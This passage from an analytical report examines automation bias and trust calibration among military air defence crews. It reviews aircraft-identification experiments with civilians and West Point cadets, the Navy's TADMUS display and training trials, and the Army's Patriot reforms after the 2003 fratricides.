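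Recent work on AI addresses the same problem. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people need to form a sound first impression of a system and also adjust their reliance on it as its performance changes or other sources contradict it. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines the question for pilots controlling collaborative combat aircraft, drones designed to fly with crewed fighters. A pilot directing several of these drones would have even less attention for checking each recommendation.

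### Whether people respond to a test record

The largest experiment on this question involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked them to use the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice attempts, participants did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

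Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or to be still in testing. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised this rate by less than two percentage points, while harder pictures raised it by about twice as much.

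People with moderate experience and knowledge of AI had the highest estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI, at 25%. The estimate was 20% for people with the least experience and knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a brief introduction to an automated weapon could make a crew more willing to follow it, and only a longer course would make them more careful. However, the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through a course.

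The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice, so participants who changed their answers were not necessarily showing automation bias.

A group of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same experiment in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

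| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but on either set of figures the cadets changed their answers much less often. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they heard that the adviser was well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their military education may be the reason.

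The cadets' response to hearing that an adviser had been extensively tested is encouraging, because it suggests that future officers pay attention to information about testing when they get it. But the experiment randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets gained nothing by relying on this reasonable cue. In real life, "extensively tested" is also a poor guide unless the operator knows what the tests found, since Patriot could have been described that way in 2003.

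The comparison with civilians is less secure. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed advice less. This probably explains only part of the gap, since in the nine-country study each extra correct practice answer was associated with a fall of only about one percentage point in changed answers. The cadets also all attended one American academy, more of them were men, and they answered three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. Their reply is reasonable for the picture task, but it does not separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the other differences between the groups.

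Kahn and colleagues count following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion, or unwarranted distrust of a computer. Someone who never changed an answer would show no automation bias but a great deal of aversion, so the cadets' low rate of changing their answers does not by itself show good judgement. Their different responses to the two descriptions are better evidence, though a description is much simpler than the mixed findings of a real weapons test.

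### Surveys of military trust in AI

The cadets also answered questions about AI in general. The survey measured net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is more accurate than people | −6.9 | +26.6 |
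| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

Cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI than civilians and more worried about its dangers. The two groups still scored nearly the same, 0.61 and 0.59, on an index that combined such answers into one measure of trust from 0 to 1. The combined score does not show the difference that matters most for a weapons crew, which is whether people expect the computer to be more accurate than they are.

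Earlier surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow found a similar mixture among military respondents. Kahn and colleagues report that some military groups trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This is some evidence that military people will not automatically accept whatever a computer recommends.

Survey answers are weak evidence of what respondents would do at a console. The cadets tended to doubt that AI was more accurate than people, yet they followed an AI adviser about as often as a human one. Attitudes towards AI in general are also weak evidence of trust in a particular weapon. An officer who is sceptical about AI may still trust an air defence system that has worked perfectly for years, because he or she doesn't think of it as AI.

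### From the experiments to a crew under attack

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. Their later work with Samotin weakens that argument, because cadets were better at the task than civilians, changed their answers less often and paid more attention to the adviser's testing. Trained crews may therefore use test findings better than results from civilians suggest.

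Information about reliability may be harder to use in combat than in these experiments. The civilians and cadets decided alone, in short sessions, soon after reading about the adviser, and Kogler reminded the soldiers of the aid's reliability immediately before each run. A Patriot or Aegis crew may learn about a fault in a course months earlier, watch a quiet screen for days and then have to remember it within seconds. None of these results shows how long the information would stay useful.

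The experiments also tested one person with one aid, whereas sailors on USS Vincennes and soldiers in the Patriot batteries in 2003 reinforced their crewmates' mistakes. An operator who knows about a fault must be willing to say so and must persuade a superior to listen, and a sailor who passed a written test on IFF faults might still say nothing while the captain prepared to fire.

Another difference is frequency, since two-thirds of the targets on Kogler's range were enemies and a new one appeared every few seconds. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that consistently accurate aids encourage automation bias. Crews whose weapon is wrong once in thousands of tracks could therefore find it much harder to act on what they know about its faults.

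Such rare errors are also very hard to measure. With the perfect aid, Kogler's soldiers faced 180 friendly targets and fired at none. If each target was an independent trial, that result would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%:

upper limit with no errors seen ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials = 3 ÷ 180

Testers would need about 61,500 trials without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate was below the 2003 figure of 1 in 20,500 sorties. Experiments of practical size can show that one kind of information works better than another, but they are too small to show that a crew is safe enough for war.

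The evidence from professionals in a realistic simulator therefore deserves more weight than answers to questions about hypothetical AI, even though the simulator involved ice instead of missiles. A closer test would randomly choose half of a group of trained air defence crews to learn which flight paths cause the computer to misclassify aircraft, while the rest received only the standard course. Weeks later, without a reminder, both groups would try to catch the occasional misclassified jet during long simulated watches, a test that Patriot crews never had. The testers would use the threshold to weigh friendly aircraft fired at against missiles let through.

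## Trials of new training, displays and command posts

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which tested new displays and training on combat teams. The Army changed Patriot's controls, training and command arrangements after 2003, and tried some of the changes in an operational test in 2006. The Navy measured its results far more carefully than the Army did. But its teams fought short, busy scenarios, whereas a Patriot crew may have to catch a single error after days of quiet.

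### The Navy's prototype display

Researchers began by watching experienced officers use their existing equipment in a simulator. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The Vincennes crew had also believed that a climbing aircraft was descending, so that error was not unique to one ship.

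The programme built a prototype display that reduced how much officers had to remember but left the decisions to them. One panel plotted an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship, along with its past path and the range of each side's weapons. Another listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it. A refined version also had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the Vincennes displays had lacked.

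Eight expert teams tried the first version. The trial focused on each team's captain and tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf. Each team went through four peacekeeping scenarios involving many ambiguous aircraft, two with the prototype and two without, so differences in skill between teams could not explain the results.

Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared near the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also more likely to defend the ship in time. They passed less sensor data by voice, which matters because the Vincennes captain had received much of his wrong information from people reading figures aloud.

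Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired at friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but this was their opinion, not a measurement. A display that makes a team quicker to defend itself could increase mistaken shots unless it also improves identification. The trial is therefore good evidence that displays can improve a crew's grasp of a situation, but only indirect evidence that they prevent fratricide.

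### Team training

The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. The complete set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours, according to Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, so the researchers chose the parts they considered most important:

- 2½ hours of computer lessons on making decisions
- 30 minutes on recognising good and bad teamwork
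- 2½ hours of simulator practice, after which teams replayed the scenario and criticised their own performance

They left out the lessons on managing stress, although stress was the programme's subject.

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports results for 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received the training, and their captains and tactical action officers used the new display. The other eight had neither. A rater who did not know which teams had received the training scored their teamwork from recordings and transcripts.

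The paper gives an F statistic for each kind of teamwork, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them. With eight teams in each group, it converts to a difference in standard deviations:

difference = √F × √(1/8 + 1/8) = √F ÷ 2

| Teamwork behaviour | F | Advantage of trained teams (standard deviations) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
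| Information exchange | 15.77 | 2.0 | Under 1% |
| Communication | 10.43 | 1.6 | Under 1% |
| Leadership and initiative | 6.31 | 1.3 | Under 3% |
| Supporting behaviour | 3.4 | 0.9 | Under 9% |

These are very large effects for less than a day of instruction, but estimates from so few teams are imprecise. The evidence is weakest for supporting behaviour, the category closest to the "forceful backup" that investigators found lacking on USS Gettysburg.

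Johnston and colleagues also wanted to know whether teams performed better without having to work harder. They put performance and self-reported workload on a common scale, on which zero is average, and combined them:

efficiency = (performance − workload) ÷ √2

A team half a standard deviation above average in performance and half below in workload would score 0.71. Captains and tactical action officers with the display averaged 0.20, against −0.32 for those without it. The other four members of each team, who had no new display in either group, showed little difference. All six members shared one performance score, so the roles differed only in how hard people said they were working. The display made the work easier for its users, but apparently not for their teammates.

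Most of the gain in efficiency came from actions that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams were acting more deliberately. That helps when an unknown aircraft is several minutes away, but a team has to make the correct decision about a missile before it hits.

The researchers could not assign officers to the groups at random, and the trained teams attended for two days instead of one. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the training from that of the display. It shows that the training and display together helped during the experiment, but not how long the benefit lasted.

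### More control for Patriot's operators

The standby arrangement for launchers had failed in the F/A-18 case, and the Army needed to replace it. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the replacement, a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents.

If the batteries had used Weapon Safe in April 2003, the tactical director could have readied the launchers without firing. But the control does not correct a wrong label, so an operator who believes that a friendly jet is a missile will still consent to firing.

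The Fire Coordination Center was intended to address that weakness. The Army put it in the Patriot battalion's command post and modelled it on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. It was meant to take over firing decisions from the small crews in the engagement control station and the battalion's existing control shelter. Hawley quotes the reasoning that having "two people inside a van" conduct engagements was "no longer viable".

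A larger team can compare more sources of information, but its members need time to talk. If consulting the center took 15 seconds, a crew could do it within the minute the RAF board estimated for the Tornado, but not within the ten seconds Hawley gave. The combat information center was not a reassuring model either, because the Vincennes crew had made its mistakes in one.

The Air Force's ban on firing without its approval was a stricter control, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, according to Hawley. Such restrictions can protect friendly aircraft even if a crew is poorly trained. But he points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives, and that in 2003 the restriction had effectively put Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm that would have done.

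### Training with surprises

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". A crew that has practised only predictable drills may never have had to decide whether the computer is wrong.

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, supported the idea but thought it could too easily be done badly. If instructors added the false missile tracks of 2003 to their scenarios, crews would soon learn to recognise them, but the next war would probably produce different faults. Hawley and Mares wanted crews to develop adaptive expertise, the ability to work out what is happening when no drill fits. Crews also had to avoid swinging from blind faith in the computer to complete mistrust.

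Crews still need specific warnings, because a crew that knows about a particular fault can deal with it faster than one that has to work it out during an attack. General practice with surprises is more useful for faults that testers have not yet found.

The Army also began teaching trainees to query the system to confirm or reject the label it had given a track. This was the most direct response to the misclassification problem, because it gave operators a way to check a label they doubted. Alpha Battery's officers had done much the same in 2003, when they checked whether a supposed missile was flying at a missile's speed. Hawley does not report how often trainees catch a wrong label this way, or how long the query takes.

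### The test of 2006

The Army tried the new software and the Fire Coordination Center together in the limited user test of Post-Deployment Build 6. The center's staff had to understand the air battle well enough to make more accurate firing decisions, and do so quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

The soldiers completed the scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance. Hawley and his team attributed this to training that concentrated on getting through events instead of on what the soldiers could do afterwards, and that spent too little time on the air battle, the subject of the test. They also blamed standards that were too low, some unsuitable teaching methods, and poor feedback to crews on their mistakes.

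During the test, crews again "shot down" friendly aircraft. Hawley calls these fratricides, and the conditions that could lead to them, "all-too-frequent". The system dropped and mismatched tracks and lost network connections, and many of the human errors of 2003 reappeared. Hawley does not say how many engagements were mistaken or how many friendly aircraft passed safely, so the results cannot be compared with the rate in Iraq.

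Planners kept the test moving by rewriting events to suit the crews, but this removed some of the situations that most needed testing. If a crew cannot handle a dropped track and planners take dropped tracks out of the script, the crew makes fewer mistakes in the test, but the danger in combat is unchanged.

Hawley's team made a strong case that the problems were serious, and the Air Defense School began work on better training. But the request to release the software included little about human performance, even though the Army's own board had blamed similar weaknesses for the shootdowns.

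### Why a hollow test misleads

Poor preparation turned the 2006 test into a hollow one, in which testers could not separate the crews' weaknesses from the system's.

An invented example shows how this could have affected the judgement of the Fire Coordination Center. The figures are mistaken shots per 100 friendly aircraft:

| | Old command arrangement | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly prepared crews | 6 | 6 |
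| Well-prepared crews | 4 | 1 |

A test using only poorly prepared crews would show no benefit from the new centre, even though the centre would prevent three-quarters of the mistakes that well-prepared crews make. If the test compared poorly prepared crews in the old arrangement with well-prepared crews in the new centre, some of the improvement attributed to the centre would come from training. Statistical analysis cannot supply results for the combinations that were not tested.

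Testers could separate the effects by running both arrangements with crews at both levels of preparation. A cheaper option is to require every crew to reach a set standard before the test, as Hawley recommends. That would test the new equipment fairly, but it would not show how ordinary crews would cope.

The 2006 test was more informative about ordinary crews than the word "hollow" suggests. The soldiers had trained for most of a year and were still not ready. If other units were going to receive similar training, they could reasonably be expected to make similar mistakes when they got the software. The Army Evaluation Center drew a similar conclusion about the training standard. The test gave much weaker evidence about the Fire Coordination Center. In 2007 Hawley still counted the center among the promising changes, but he reported no result showing that it had improved firing decisions.

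### A demonstration with one battalion

After the test showed what poor preparation looked like, Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried to demonstrate good preparation with soldiers from 5-52 Air Defense Artillery, an operational Patriot unit. The trainer was the reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (Hawley, 2007, *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*).

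Patriot units normally practised on their own equipment, which could generate simulated air battles. For advanced exercises they went to a separate facility that could connect them to the other units and headquarters involved in a firing decision. Staff there often found that visiting crews first needed extensive remedial lessons. The crews had learned the basics at home but had missed the intermediate training that would have prepared them for a complicated battle.

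The demonstration filled that gap with a stand-alone simulator, new lessons and expert military instructors. It used deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat tasks they find difficult and get detailed feedback after each attempt. Repeating a familiar battle drill would not qualify, because the crew would mostly be practising what it could already do.

The team wanted to find out how well this training worked and whether soldiers would accept it. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley reports positive results on both counts, but he gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. His team had also helped design the training. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that a unit could run such a course, but weak evidence that the course would reduce fratricide.

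Units became able to obtain the simulators, but four years later the Army had made little progress on reorganising courses around deliberate practice, which the team considered most important. A simulator is a one-time purchase, but deliberate practice needs expert instructors and time in the unit's schedule every year, and the Army kept moving experienced people to other jobs. Hawley notes that operators of such systems need several years of full-time work to become fully competent.

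### What had changed by 2017

Hawley credited the Army with real improvements fourteen years after the shootdowns, but thought it had avoided the harder reforms.

| Changed | Not changed enough |
|---|---|
| The Army accepted that the system can be wrong | Training was not substantially longer |
| Firing decisions received more oversight | Crews still moved on before becoming truly proficient |
| Courses included incidents like those of 2003 | Most changes were additions to old courses |
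| Trainees learned to query track labels | The Army had not adopted the recommended new approaches to training |

Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised. This supports Hawley and Mares's warning that adding a few known surprises would not be enough. Crews might have made many more mistakes without the reforms, so these results do not show that the reforms failed. Hawley reports no error rates from before and after the changes.

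He was also judging whether the Army had followed his own advice, which could have made him harder to satisfy. But DOT&E, which had no stake in his training proposals, had reached a similar conclusion about Patriot crews in three successive tests.

### Whether training can be enough

The argument for better training is strong. Patriot crews had trained to a low standard, the Navy's trained teams shared information much better, and even good equipment needs a competent user. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that operators given more control needed more training, because each design change also changed how crews had to work.

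By 2017, however, Hawley doubted that training could solve the whole problem. He wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring a nearly autonomous system and stepping in when it fails, and he thought it unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. He placed Patriot in what the design researcher Donald Norman calls the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the computer is not reliable enough to work alone but people do too little of the work to stay ready to take over.

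The disagreement depends on why crews miss errors. A crew has to notice that something may be wrong and then judge it correctly:

chance of catching an error = chance of noticing it in time × chance of judging it correctly

Suppose a crew notices half of the computer's errors in time and judges 40% of those correctly. It then catches 20% of all errors. If training raises correct judgements to 90%, the crew catches 45%. Training in judgement alone cannot raise this above 50%, because the crew still fails to notice the other half in time.

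The TADMUS results provide little evidence about that limit. The officers in the final experiment knew that a 30-minute scenario was about to begin and that researchers were watching. They had plenty to do, so the trial tested judgement under pressure much more than vigilance.

Some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. Hawley cited air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay alert to small signs of trouble. He did not think Patriot units met that standard, and he warned that such organisations often need their own culture, which can bring them into conflict with the larger service. The comparison is imperfect because air traffic controllers and flight-deck crews handle aircraft constantly, while a Patriot crew gets far less practice at its most important decision.

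Giving people more of the work would keep them involved, but it could be disastrous in a mass missile attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator takes 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, the crew can approve only six shots in that time. Even Hawley accepts heavy automation for such attacks.

Commanders can reduce this conflict by choosing the mode to suit the situation. Weapon Safe gives a crew the chance to query a doubtful track when friendly aircraft are numerous and missiles are rare, while automatic mode makes more sense when a mass attack is likely and friendly aircraft can stay away. Commanders can largely make that choice beforehand, when they have more time and information than an operator has after a missile symbol appears.

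Using automatic mode only for ballistic missiles is not a sufficient safeguard, because the computer classifies which tracks are ballistic missiles. The batteries in the F/A-18 case were using that setting. Choosing the mode in advance is also risky because, if the first large attack is a surprise, some missiles may get through before the crew can switch to automatic.
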